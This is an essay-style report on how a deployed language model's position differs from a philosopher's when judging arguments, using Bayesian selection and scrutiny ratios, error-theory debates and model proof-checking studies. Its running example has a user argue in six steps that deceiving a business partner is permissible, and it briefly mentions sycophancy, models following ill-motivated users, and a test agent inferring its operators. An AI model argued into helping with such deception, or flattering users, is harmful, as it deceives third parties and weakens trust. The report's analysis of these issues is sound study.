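# How a deployed language model's epistemic position differs from a human philosopher's

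## How a language model and a philosopher each meet an argument

A reasoner's epistemic position is everything in its situation that affects how well it can tell true claims from false ones, including the evidence it has, the time available, whom it can ask, and what it remembers. Two equally able reasoners can be in very different positions when they meet the same argument. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, usually meets an argument within a single conversation. It cannot identify who is making the argument, which may be a person or another program, and it replies within seconds or minutes. An academic philosopher usually reads the argument in a text with a named author and has months to answer.

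Some arguments look sound but are not. When philosophers suspect this of an argument, they routinely discount it, giving it less weight than it appears to deserve. It is less clear whether a language model's position gives it reason to discount arguments more heavily than a philosopher should, and if so, which parts of that position do.

### The model's side

*Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares a chat to a film script with the assistant's lines torn off. The model predicts a sensible next word, adds it to the script, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Its predictions depend on its weights, the huge set of numbers that training adjusts. The developer freezes them after training, so the weights of a deployed model, one in use by the public or businesses, do not change during a conversation.

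According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026), deployed language models learn nothing from the people who talk to them and change only when the developer trains and releases a new version. If a user talks a model into a new moral view on Monday, that conversation does not change the model other people use on Tuesday. The situation had not changed much by late November, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still listed basic learning abilities among the things models lack (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

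During a conversation, a model has a context, the text it can take into account when it writes its next reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the context to a working memory in *Context windows*. Its larger models can hold a million tokens. The University of New Mexico estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so that is some 750,000 words, far more than any ordinary argument needs. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills. When a conversation outgrows the limit, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary.

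After a model replies to a user, it does no further work on the matter until the next message arrives. The software around the model then normally sends it the whole conversation again, with the new message at the end. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* explains that the earlier replies in this record need not have come from Claude, because a developer can write them. If a model's context shows it accepting a premise four messages ago, the model has the text of that acceptance but no separate memory of having given it.

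The context often also includes a system prompt and reasoning that the model writes out before it replies. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the business that runs the product. According to IBM's *What is a context window?*, users often cannot see it, although it shapes how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Features overview* describes a mode in which Claude determines for each request whether to reason first and for how long. Newer Claude models keep this reasoning by default when the user writes again, while older ones keep only the reply.

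Developers can add search tools, which let the model look up papers and web pages in the middle of a reply, and stored memory, which carries notes from one conversation to the next. They can also run the model as an agent that works through a long task in many steps, using tools as it goes. Anthropic offers agents that start on a schedule, hand work to other agents, consult a more capable model, or submit their output to a separate grader until it meets a set standard.

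Some of these are more common than others. By late 2026 memory is a normal part of the big consumer products. It reached Claude's free users in March (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature*, 2026), and ChatGPT's free plan already had it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists memory as on by default for individual plans, though a user can switch it off for a single chat. Search is common too. The sample ChatGPT replies in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of ChatGPT's memory, cite shops and restaurants from the live web. Long agent runs are commercially available, but someone has to set up the task, and a person who opens a chat window to argue about ethics usually hasn't done so. Many businesses also build on the bare model with only a system prompt.

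Memory in these products consists of notes, mostly about the user, that the software puts into the context. The model's weights don't change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. OpenAI runs a background process that goes over past chats, and judges it by whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, respects preferences and keeps its notes up to date. Anthropic lists roles, projects and working habits among the things its memory covers, and by default leaves out politics and religious belief. Neither company mentions keeping a record of the arguments the model has considered and what it concluded about them. On Claude's paid plans, the model can search a user's old chats and could find last month's debate that way, but it can't search other users' chats.

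### The philosopher's side

A philosopher with a new argument typically drafts it, shows the draft to colleagues and reads it to a seminar, where the audience has an hour to look for mistakes. The philosopher then submits a revised version to a journal, whose editor asks specialist referees whether to publish it and what to fix. Once it is published, anyone can respond to the argument.

A recent dispute about moral error theory shows the later stages. Moral error theory is the view that moral claims are attempts to state facts and that all of them are false. Christine Tiefensee and others have objected that the view contradicts itself. By a standard principle of the logic of duty, every action is either permissible or impermissible. The error theorist denies that killing is impermissible, so must accept that it is permissible. Yet permissibility seems to be a moral property, and the error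 theorist says there are none. Bart Streumer and Daniel Wodak answered by rejecting the principle. Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, thinks they gave up too much, and keeps the principle by separating two senses of "permissible". Pouring a coffee is permissible in the weak sense because no reason forbids it. Killing in self-defence is permissible in a strong sense because a positive reason justifies what would otherwise be forbidden. An error theorist can then grant that every act is weakly permissible while denying that any act is strongly permissible.

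The journal received Hamer's article on 21 April 2025 and accepted it on 30 December. It took those eight months to add one contribution to an exchange that was already several papers long, and others may still reply to it.

The wider debate is also still open. Most philosophers treat J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) as the founding statement of error theory. The theory's defenders are still looking for better arguments. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* starts from the complaint that the leading ones, by Richard Joyce, Jonas Olson and Streumer, are very similar in structure. Philosophers even disagree about the founding text. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that Mackie was no kind of moral nihilist, even though the book's first chapter opens by denying objective values. A philosopher who takes up the subject now starts with this history and knows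 that capable people have examined the same premises closely and still disagree.

Most moral philosophers decide what to believe by some version of reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous. They adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases, in light of the relevant arguments, until the two agree. Either can be revised. Someone who is surer that torturing babies for fun is wrong than of any premise behind error theory can reject the theory on that ground, while someone else might give up the judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted the judgements to come from people who are well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. In its full form, the method requires considering every plausible principle and every argument for it. Nobody manages this, but a philosopher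 can make a fair attempt over a career, which is hardly possible in a single conversation.

### An argument in six steps

In this invented example, a user brings up error theory in a chat with a language model. The model cannot identify the user, who wants to falsely tell a business partner that a buyer has pulled out of a deal. The user makes the following argument one message at a time, asking after each step whether the model can find a fault in it.

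1. A claim such as "lying is wrong" tries to state a fact, so it is either true or false.
2. The fact it tries to state is an objective one: that there is a reason against lying which holds for everybody, whatever they happen to want.
3. No reasons of that kind exist.
4. So every claim that some act is wrong is false.
5. "It would be wrong to deceive the business partner" is a claim of that sort, so it is false.
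6. So there is nothing wrong with deceiving the business partner.

The first four steps follow the usual case for error theory. Philosophers dispute the premises, especially step 3. One well-known reply, which 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Error Theory* explains for beginners, appeals to reasons for belief. The evidence that the Earth orbits the Sun seems to give everyone a reason to believe it, whatever their desires. If reasons for belief can be independent of desires, it is hard to see why moral reasons cannot. Error theorists have answers to this, and the user in the example knows them.

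In step 6, "nothing wrong with" can carry either of the senses that Hamer separates. If it means only that no moral reason forbids the deception, it follows from the earlier steps. If it means that something justifies the deception, it does not follow, since an error theorist denies that there are moral reasons of either kind. The example uses the first, weaker sense. Even then, the conclusion helps the user less than it appears to. Streumer holds that the best arguments for error theory apply to every judgement about what anyone has reason to do or believe. If that is right, then, as he puts it in IAI's *What If There’s Nothing You Should Do?*, there is nothing whatsoever that anyone should do. It would follow that there is no reason to help with the lie either.

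In the example, the model faces an apparently flawless argument. It checks each step and finds no mistake, though there may be one. A philosopher could be in the same position, and both would have to decide how much weight to give an argument they can't refute. But the philosopher can set the paper aside and come back to it later, while the model has a user waiting for a reply.

### Limits of the model and limits of the deployment

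The contrast so far is between typical cases, and there are many exceptions. Philosophers also argue live, over dinner or in the question period after a talk, and sometimes concede points that they take back the next morning. Some models have days to work, a library to search, files of their own notes and other agents to consult. A philosopher who has to answer on the spot may be in a worse position to judge an argument than a model on a long research task.

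The same model can run in a bare chat window in one product and as a week-long research agent in another, so it helps to ask whether each limit comes from the model or from its deployment.

| Limit | Where it belongs | What can ease it |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation leaves no trace in the weights | Model | A new version from the developer |
| The context has a maximum size, and recall weakens as it fills | Model | Summaries, at the price of lost detail |
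| No record of earlier conversations | Deployment | Stored memory, search of past chats |
| No sources beyond training and context | Deployment | Web search, access to documents |
| One quick reply per message | Deployment | More reasoning before the reply, long agent runs |
| Nobody else checks the reasoning | Deployment | Other agents, a grader, a human reviewer |
| No knowledge of who is writing | Mostly deployment | Verified details in the system prompt |

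The table's first row is less clear-cut than it looks. Developers could let weights change in use, and many businesses would like a model that learns on the job. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives two reasons for caution: neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn new things, and a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else. If users who push back on refusals usually turn out to be legitimate, a model that learned from them could gradually stop refusing. So developers freeze the weights partly by choice and partly in response to an unsolved problem. Freezing also protects the model from persistent users, because arguing in one chat can't change the weights used in the next.

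This distinction affects how much a model should discount an argument. If a model should distrust an argument because it cannot look anything up, that reason disappears once a developer adds a search tool. The model can tell that it has the tool because its context includes descriptions of its tools. Other facts about a deployment are harder for the model to detect. In the example, the text may not show whether a person will review the reply before anyone acts on it, or whether the user has already tried the same six steps in twenty other chats.

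## How much an argument should count when no flaw can be found

A reasoner who checks an argument and finds no mistake has learned something, but perhaps not much. Arguments for true conclusions often pass such a check, but so do arguments for false ones if the mistake is hidden well enough. How much the result should change the reasoner's confidence in the conclusion depends on how often each of these happens. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact amount.

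### The odds formula

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. When new evidence arrives, the rule multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

When someone meets an apparently flawless argument, two things have happened. The argument reached them, and it survived their checking. The probability of both is the probability that the argument reaches them, times the probability that it survives once it has. So the multiplier in Bayes' rule splits into two factors:

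posterior odds = prior odds × selection ratio × scrutiny ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the conclusion is true before the reasoner encounters the argument, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Let C mean that the conclusion is true, R that an argument of this kind reaches the reasoner, and N that the reasoner finds no flaw in it. The vertical bar means "given".

- Selection ratio = P(R | C) ÷ P(R | not C)
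- Scrutiny ratio = P(N | R and C) ÷ P(N | R and not C)

The selection ratio is how much more likely one is to encounter such an argument if its conclusion is true than if it is false. A case from Jeremy Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) illustrates this. A surgeon tells an injured worker that a wrist bone is broken, but the employer wants a second opinion from the company doctor. The worker sees the X-ray on that doctor's desk, with the bone circled and a note that there is no visible fracture. The worker can't see a break either, but isn't trained to read X-rays.

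If the company doctor is honest, they are much more likely to write such a note when the bone is intact. The selection ratio for "the bone is not broken" is then well above 1, and the worker should be less sure of the surgeon's diagnosis. But if the company doctor would have written something convincing whether or not the bone was broken, the ratio is 1, and the worker has no new reason to doubt the surgeon.

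The scrutiny ratio is how many times more likely an argument is to survive checking if its conclusion is true than if it is false. It depends on who checks and how. Arguments for true conclusions sometimes fail, either because the argument itself is bad or because people see mistakes that aren't there.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reasoner gives a conclusion a prior probability of 1% and that the selection ratio is 1. Arguments for true conclusions survive this reasoner's checking 90% of the time, and arguments for false ones survive 10% of the time. The scrutiny ratio is therefore 9, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99 and the posterior probability is about 8.3%. A second reasoner also passes 90% of arguments for true conclusions, but passes 60% of arguments for false ones. The scrutiny ratio is then only 1.5, and the posterior is about 1.5%. Both reasoners would say that they looked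 hard and found nothing wrong, but the first reasoner's probability should rise about fifteen times as much as the second's.

The starting point matters as well. With the same illustrative ratios, and the selection ratio still at 1, the posteriors come out as follows.

| Prior probability | Scrutiny ratio 1 | Scrutiny ratio 1.5 | Scrutiny ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 14.3% | 50% |
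| 50% | 50% | 60% | 90% |

Someone who treats "I found no mistake" as "there is no mistake" is in effect assuming that arguments for false conclusions never survive scrutiny. That makes the scrutiny ratio infinite, so they must accept the conclusion outright. Discounting an apparently flawless argument means replacing that assumption with a realistic estimate of how often such arguments survive.

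The formula considers only the fact that somebody found no flaw. This may seem to undervalue a valid argument with true premises, which guarantees its conclusion no matter who checks it. The justification comes from work on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning on a question is. First-order evidence is evidence about the question itself. In an example Fantl borrows from the philosopher David Christensen, someone solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that they have taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong nearly every time. They are among the other 20%, and their reasoning was perfect. Christensen thinks they should still become much less confident.

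Roger White worries that discounting an argument in which no flaw can be found gives too little credit to a deduction that really was competent. Fantl replies that people who lack the training to judge an argument are not deducing competently, so White's point doesn't help them. How often arguments of that kind fool them matters more than what this one proves.

### When an argument counts for nothing

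If both ratios are 1, the posterior equals the prior, so an apparently flawless argument should not change the reader's belief. The blogger Scott Alexander describes an example of this situation in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to those rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

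This ended when Alexander read other fringe authors, who were almost as persuasive but whose theories could not all be true. For example, one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. He decided to go with the professors of archaeology and ignore further arguments, however good they sounded. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way".

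Reading rival theories is a rough way to measure one's own scrutiny ratio. If five incompatible theories all seem proven, at least four of them are false, and the reader missed the flaws in the arguments for them. Fantl makes a similar point about controversial questions in general. Both sides often have apparently flawless arguments, and at most one side is right, so a large share of such arguments must have false conclusions.

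Alexander recommends this attitude only for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about", though he suggests that people with little education need it more widely. It also has a drawback, because the people who never learn to ignore arguments, though more likely to become terrorists or follow cranks, are also the ones who can notice when something everyone believes is wrong.

An experiment with chatbots gives some idea of how close ordinary listeners come to the limit. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so when the model argued in favour, it was nearly always defending a falsehood.

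The first study had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between these two changes was not statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies slightly higher than those against, at 4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale.

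On these averages, arguments for false conclusions were as persuasive as arguments for true ones. But debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while the case for the conspiracy moved 7% that far. When the researchers told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the case for the conspiracies moved people by 4.6 points, while debunking moved them by 11.

Shifts in belief are only a stand-in for whether an argument survives checking, since the participants were chatting and hadn't been told to look for mistakes. Still, the results suggest that listeners come close to Alexander's limit when they can't judge the evidence and the arguer is free to make things up. Outside those conditions, an argument that survives checking is usually worth something, even if much less than it seems.

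### Fantl's case for standing firm

Fantl defends the bolder claim that someone who knows something can still know it, and be just as sure of it, after meeting an apparently flawless argument against it, even if they can't find the mistake. Fantl calls this view dogmatism, meaning a theory about knowledge rather than a character trait. Hardly anyone disputes it for arguments like Zeno's, which seem to show that nothing moves, but Fantl extends it to controversial matters such as whether vaccines cause autism.

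The case starts from the idea that unsurprising evidence counts for less. If a coin lands heads once, that is very weak evidence that it is weighted towards heads, because a fair coin lands heads half the time. A thousand heads in a row is very strong evidence, because a fair coin would almost never do that. Likewise, if false conclusions often have arguments that seem flawless, people should change their minds very little when they meet such an argument.

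Fantl puts this in terms of Bayes' rule. Here, an argument is misleading if its conclusion is false. The probability that an argument is misleading, given that it seems flawless, is the prior probability that it is misleading times P(seems flawless | misleading) ÷ P(seems flawless). If that fraction is 1, the probability doesn't fall, and someone who knew that the conclusion was false still knows it. The book includes a short proof that the fraction is 1 whenever misleading and non-misleading arguments are equally likely to seem flawless, which this report calls a scrutiny ratio of 1. If the ratio is a little higher, the person can still know that the conclusion is false, provided that they started out more certain than knowledge requires.

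Misleading arguments are likely to seem flawless to a layperson quite often. Clever people try to refute every controversial claim, including those the layperson knows to be true, and they often use methods the layperson can't judge. So there could easily be an argument against such a claim in which the layperson would find no fault. Fantl calls this the Principle of Modesty. The modesty is about one's ability to spot mistakes, whereas modesty normally means being less sure of one's beliefs. Anyone who accepts the principle already expects such arguments to exist, and has little reason to be alarmed when one turns up.

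This also bears on a puzzle that philosophers usually credit to Saul Kripke. If someone knows that Tom stole the book, then any evidence that he didn't must be misleading, so it seems that they may ignore it. The standard solution is that new evidence can destroy their knowledge, and then they may no longer ignore the evidence. Fantl can accept this for surprising evidence and deny that it holds in general for evidence that everyone expected.

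Fantl considers and rejects several ways to tell which arguments people should expect to be fooled by. Trusting perception over theory doesn't work, because perception can also be fooled, as magic tricks show. Distrusting an argument because similar ones have failed before would undercut much of science, where many convincing theories have turned out to be false, even though this approach is tempting, particularly for arguments with racist conclusions.

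Fantl concludes that how much such an argument should count depends on the person's expertise. People are bad at judging arguments that rely on kinds of evidence or methods they don't know well. Someone who knows no statistics should not be surprised to find nothing wrong with a statistical case for psychic powers, even if it is full of mistakes. Fantl's Novice Knowledge Principle is that people in this position can often keep their knowledge even though they can't find a flaw in the argument against it. Fantl argues that this self-doubt need not undermine the person's own view, because people can be good judges of one kind of evidence and poor judges of another.

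It follows that amateurs may dismiss some arguments more easily than experts can. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an amateur and an expert are each 99% sure that a conclusion is false, and that knowing this requires being at least 95% sure. The amateur's scrutiny ratio is 1.5, so after finding no flaw in the argument, the amateur is still about 98.5% sure. The expert's ratio is 9, so the expert drops to about 91.7% and no longer knows that the conclusion is false. Fantl thinks this is the right result. The amateur can say that they wouldn't have spotted the mistake anyway, but the expert can't. Experts also come across fewer misleading arguments that seem flawless to them, so they don't end up worse off overall.

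Trick proofs that 1 equals 0 are an exception. They use school algebra, which most people can follow, so lack of expertise is no reason to dismiss them. Fantl grants that the Novice Knowledge Principle can't explain why people may dismiss them, and leaves room for other explanations. The odds formula supplies one, because the prior probability that 1 equals 0 is so low that no realistic likelihood ratio could make the claim worth taking seriously.

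### What protects the amateur

*Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (Fantl, 2024) answers several objections that the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne raised in a symposium on the book. One objection is that amateurs should do what an expert would do. An expert who found no flaw in the argument would become less confident, so the amateur should too. It seems odd for amateurs to keep their confidence only because they never did the expert's work.

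Fantl replies that an amateur can instead reason that the argument would look worrying to them even if it were flawed, and that an expert could presumably say where it goes wrong.

In the illustrative example, the amateur gives the conclusion a probability of about 1.5% after hearing the argument. If an expert would pass 90% of arguments for true conclusions and 10% of arguments for false ones, even when the amateur found no flaw, the amateur should expect the expert to find a flaw about 89% of the time. The amateur would therefore be mistaken to act as though an expert had already checked the argument and found nothing wrong. Fantl accepts that an amateur who learns that an expert really did find no flaw may well no longer know that the conclusion is false.

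Fantl holds that people can sometimes know a claim is true just because it strikes them as obvious. Ballantyne also challenges this source of confidence, one of the amateur's main ones, because amateurs haven't formed their sense of what is obvious from a representative sample of the evidence. Fantl answers that nobody needs to be a moral philosopher to know that certain acts are horribly wrong. Laypeople also have other support for many of their beliefs, such as the belief that the Earth goes round the Sun.

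That last example raises a different objection. Most people know that the Earth goes round the Sun because they trust astronomers. Perhaps that trust, rather than their being amateurs, also entitles them to ignore a clever argument against it. Someone who reads a slick article denying that smoking causes cancer can rely on medical researchers, who know about such articles and still think that it does. Without their judgment, the reader has only the small part of the evidence that a layperson can follow, and no reason to think it is typical of the rest.

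This dispute tends to conflate two separate parts of the odds formula, the scrutiny ratio and the starting probability. Lack of skill brings the scrutiny ratio down towards 1, so the argument does little to change the amateur's probability. But it doesn't give the amateur a good starting probability. A person who starts at 50% and meets an argument with a ratio of 1 stays at 50%. On specialised questions, the high starting probability usually does come from experts, as the objection holds. Fantl also relies on experts when discussing global warming, where laypeople can't assess the climate data but can assess scientists' testimony.

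The advice to disregard arguments against what one knows is also hard to follow, because people often think they know things that they don't. Fantl concedes that the book is not a complete guide, but thinks that its principles can still be true. Similarly, "If the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot" is true, even though someone who wrongly believes the gun is empty may kill a person by relying on it. The concession matters because a confident but mistaken reasoner could use Fantl's principle to disregard the arguments that would correct the mistake. The odds formula has no exemption for things one knows, although its results are only as good as the estimates put into it.

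### Leaving the question to experts

Michael Huemer takes the appeal to experts much further in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He asks how an ordinary person should form a view on a public controversy such as gun control. They can accept what most experts believe, suspend judgement, or weigh the arguments themselves. Teachers usually recommend weighing the arguments, but Huemer thinks this is usually the worst choice for anyone who wants to hold true beliefs and avoid false ones.

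When experts agree on a question, a layperson who weighs the arguments and reaches the same view has gained nothing. If the layperson reaches a different view, the experts are still more likely to be right, since they know more and have spent longer on the question. When experts disagree, even people with these advantages have failed to settle the question, so there is little reason to trust a layperson's answer.

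Huemer imagines a sincere student who has passed a critical thinking course, studied metaethics carefully, and concluded that moral judgements do not state facts. Few professors would adopt that view on the student's word. But if the student's method is too unreliable for the professor to trust, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

A natural compromise is to use both the experts' opinion and one's own. Huemer compares them to two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Suppose the experts are the more accurate device, their errors are independent of one's own, and the odds start out even. The experts' verdict brings the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If one's own judgement disagrees, it divides the odds by 1.5, which leaves about 73%. An ideal reasoner would make that small adjustment. Huemer worries that real people give their own impressions far too much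 weight, and lose more accuracy that way than the extra information could add.

In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya (2013) replies that nobody can follow this advice without thinking critically. People have to work out who the relevant experts are, which sources to trust, and what most of the experts believe. This can be hard. Fantl cites a 2016 study by the Stanford History Education Group in which American students, from middle school to college, did badly at telling who was behind the material they read online.

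Vaidya is right that deference takes judgement. But finding out what most doctors think is often easier than evaluating a medical trial, and much of Huemer's case therefore still holds. Vaidya also argues that critical thinking has value beyond its reliability, and points out that a beginner sometimes finds a counterexample specialists missed.

Huemer's rule gives a fairly clear result for the conversation about moral error theory, in which a user argues in six steps that there is nothing wrong with deceiving a business partner. Specialists disagree about step 3, the premise that no reasons apply to everyone regardless of what they want. So the model should suspend judgement on that step, however well the user defends it, and without that step the user has not established the conclusion.

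### When the checker is good

The better a reasoner is at finding mistakes, the less it can rely on the amateur's excuse. This is awkward for language models, because their developers keep making them better at finding them. Suppose the illustrative reasoner, who passes 90% of arguments for true conclusions and 10% of those for false ones, improves until it passes only 1% of those for false ones. The scrutiny ratio is now 90, and one apparently flawless argument raises the probability of a conclusion from 1% to about 48%. Fewer false conclusions get through, but each one that does will be much more convincing. The 1% also has to hold for the arguments the model actually meets, which may be harder than those in a test.

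In mathematics there is enough data to estimate the ratio roughly. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports a test in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored proofs from withdrawn machine-learning papers from 0 to 10 for the severity of their problems. It gave 5 or more to 12 of the 17 proofs in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw, and to 2 of the 13 that reviewers had described as correct. If a score below 5 counts as survival, about 85% of the correct proofs and 29% of the flawed ones survived, a ratio of about 2.9.

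The scrutiny ratio is probably lower than that figure, which compares flawed proofs with sound ones. The scrutiny ratio compares false conclusions with true ones, and a flawed proof can have a true conclusion. The sample is also small, and the model had instructions to assume that every proof had a problem.

How a model checks a proof makes a large difference. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), the simpler checkers missed the mistakes in invalid proofs and also rejected valid ones, sometimes because of gaps that didn't exist. Taken at face value, those results put the ratio of the pass rate for valid proofs to the pass rate for invalid ones below 1, so passing the check would be evidence that a proof is invalid. A stricter agent, which went through each proof step by step, caught all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. The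 ratio in that sample is infinite, but 10 invalid proofs are too few to rule out that the agent misses as many as a quarter of all invalid proofs.

It matters how often sound arguments survive checking as well as how often flawed ones do, but some tests measure only one of these rates. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), two models each judged deliberately flawed proofs of two theorems and rejected all of them, but a program that rejected everything would have done equally well. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) raises the same problem about a prompt that led models to miss almost no errors, since they may have been calling most proofs wrong. The study also found that small models miss more errors than the most advanced ones, while raising no more false alarms. An advanced model's failure to find an error is therefore better evidence that a proof is sound than a small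 model's, though a varied set of prompts helped the small models catch up.

Nobody can measure the ratio for philosophy in this way, because philosophy has no agreed list of true and false conclusions. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) got round this by asking people to rate critiques of arguments and comparing models' ratings with theirs. One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

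One critique mistakenly objects that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what she believes. The better objection is that calling all her beliefs true already endorses her moral ones. The three human raters scored the critique at or near zero overall, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 out of 1 for strength and 1 for correctness. More capable models generally did better on the dataset, but letting a model reason for longer usually didn't help. These models are from 2025, and current ones are likely to be better.

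In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models propose definitions of 20 concepts, attack them with counterexamples and repair them. A model acting as judge accepted about twice as many counterexamples as human experts did, and it agreed only moderately with the human judges on individual cases. The moderate agreement matters more for the scrutiny ratio, which falls when a checker can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Seeing too many flaws doesn't by itself lower the ratio, because a checker that threw out half of all arguments at random would halve both survival rates.

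A model can therefore be close to an expert on some steps of an argument and closer to an amateur on others. In the error theory conversation, it can check whether step 5 follows from step 4 about as well as anyone, so finding no mistake there is good evidence that there isn't one. But people who have spent years on step 3 still disagree about it, so a model that finds nothing wrong with it in a few minutes has learned very little about whether it is true.

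### What justifies a discount

The formula shows which differences between a model's position and a philosopher's should affect how much an argument counts. When both start with the same prior odds and meet the same argument, the model should end up less confident in the conclusion than the philosopher only if a difference lowers its selection ratio or its scrutiny ratio. Having less time, for example, is a reason for the model to discount the argument more if it makes the model miss more mistakes, but not otherwise. A difference can also raise one of the ratios, in which case the model should discount the argument less than the philosopher does.

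If the model and the philosopher start from different prior odds, they may end up with different beliefs about the conclusion even though the argument multiplies both sets of odds by the same factor. In that case, neither is discounting the argument more than the other.

Some differences change neither ratio. A mistake by the model may do more harm than the same mistake in a philosophy journal, for instance because a user is about to act on the answer. This gives the model a reason to require a higher probability before acting on the conclusion or helping someone else act on it, but it doesn't make the conclusion less likely to be true.

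## Not knowing who is arguing or how the argument was chosen

A model usually has to judge whoever is making an argument by the text alone. If a user writes "I teach metaethics at a university", the model can consider whether the rest of the message reads like a specialist's work. If the user gives a name, a model with a search tool might find a lecturer with that name, but it can't tell whether the user is that lecturer.

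The user's purpose is even harder to establish. The six-step argument that there is nothing wrong with deceiving a business partner could come, word for word, from a student preparing for an exam, a philosopher trying out an objection, someone who wants permission to lie, or a tester at an AI company checking whether the model gives in.

Tests are common enough that a model can't rule out being in one. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its security testers, evaluations, training environments and other sources for cases where its models had reached the internet by mistake. The figure shows that models do a great deal of work with no member of the public involved, though not how many of the transcripts contained a philosophical argument.

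A model can sometimes know who is arguing with it. A business can put verified details about a user in the system prompt, and an agent with tools can sometimes work out more than it was told. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran an agent in a sealed-off test environment and took steps to hide who was testing it. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent still named the organisation and inferred who one of its human operators was. But the model can't tell from a name why that person is making the argument.

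A philosopher reading a journal article knows the author's name and university, and can look up what else the author has written and how it held up. An editor and usually about two referees thought the article worth printing. An author who publishes an argument they know is bad also risks their reputation, while an anonymous user can send one to a chatbot without that risk.

Referees often don't know who wrote the paper they are judging, which puts them closer to the model's position. But they know that an editor sent it to them, and that its author was willing to have specialists look for mistakes in it.

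### Whether the source should matter

Introductory logic courses teach that rejecting an argument because of who gives it is a fallacy. If the six steps about moral error theory prove their conclusion, they prove it whether a professor or a swindler typed them. So it may seem that who is arguing and how the argument was chosen should not affect how much the argument counts.

Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who sends it, but the model can make mistakes when checking it. The model could ignore the sender completely only if it never accepted an argument for a false conclusion. If it sometimes does, its confidence in an argument that passes its check should depend partly on how many arguments for false conclusions people send.

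The objection is weakest for premises that nobody can check by thinking alone. Suppose the user adds that the two business partners agreed last year to let each other bluff about buyers. The false story would then be more like a bluff in poker than an ordinary lie. The model can work out what would follow from such an agreement, but its only evidence that the agreement exists is the user's word. The strength of that evidence depends on the user's honesty and on what they stand to gain.

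Other parts of the argument are easier to check. The model can use reasoning alone to test whether step 5 follows from step 4. If the user claims that most philosophers accept error theory, a model with a search tool can look for a survey instead of taking the claim on trust.

Even when the model can check an argument completely, the sender's aims still matter because they affect which arguments the model sees. For example, a company might run ten drug trials and publish only the three that favour its drug. Even if those three were faultless, a reader who checked every line would be too confident in the drug, because the company held back the other seven.

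People seem to take such incentives into account. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it had private funding. Psychologists call the habit of monitoring other people's reliability and motives epistemic vigilance. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes vigilance as linking a listener's beliefs about a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives to how far the speaker's words should change the listener's mind. It interprets two known faults of language models as failures of vigilance: following instructions from users with bad motives, and sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the merits.

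### How the mix of senders changes the result

The selection ratio quantifies this. The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that apparently flawless arguments are as easy to find for false conclusions as for true ones. Careful senders look into each argument before passing it on, and withhold 80% of those with false conclusions but none of those with true ones. The other senders pass on every argument.

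If 90% of senders are careful, 28% of the arguments for false conclusions arrive (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28). All the arguments for true conclusions arrive, so the selection ratio is 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6. If only 30% of senders are careful, 76% of the arguments for false conclusions arrive (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76), and the ratio falls to about 1.3.

The table shows what this does to a conclusion with a prior probability of 1%, for checkers of different quality.

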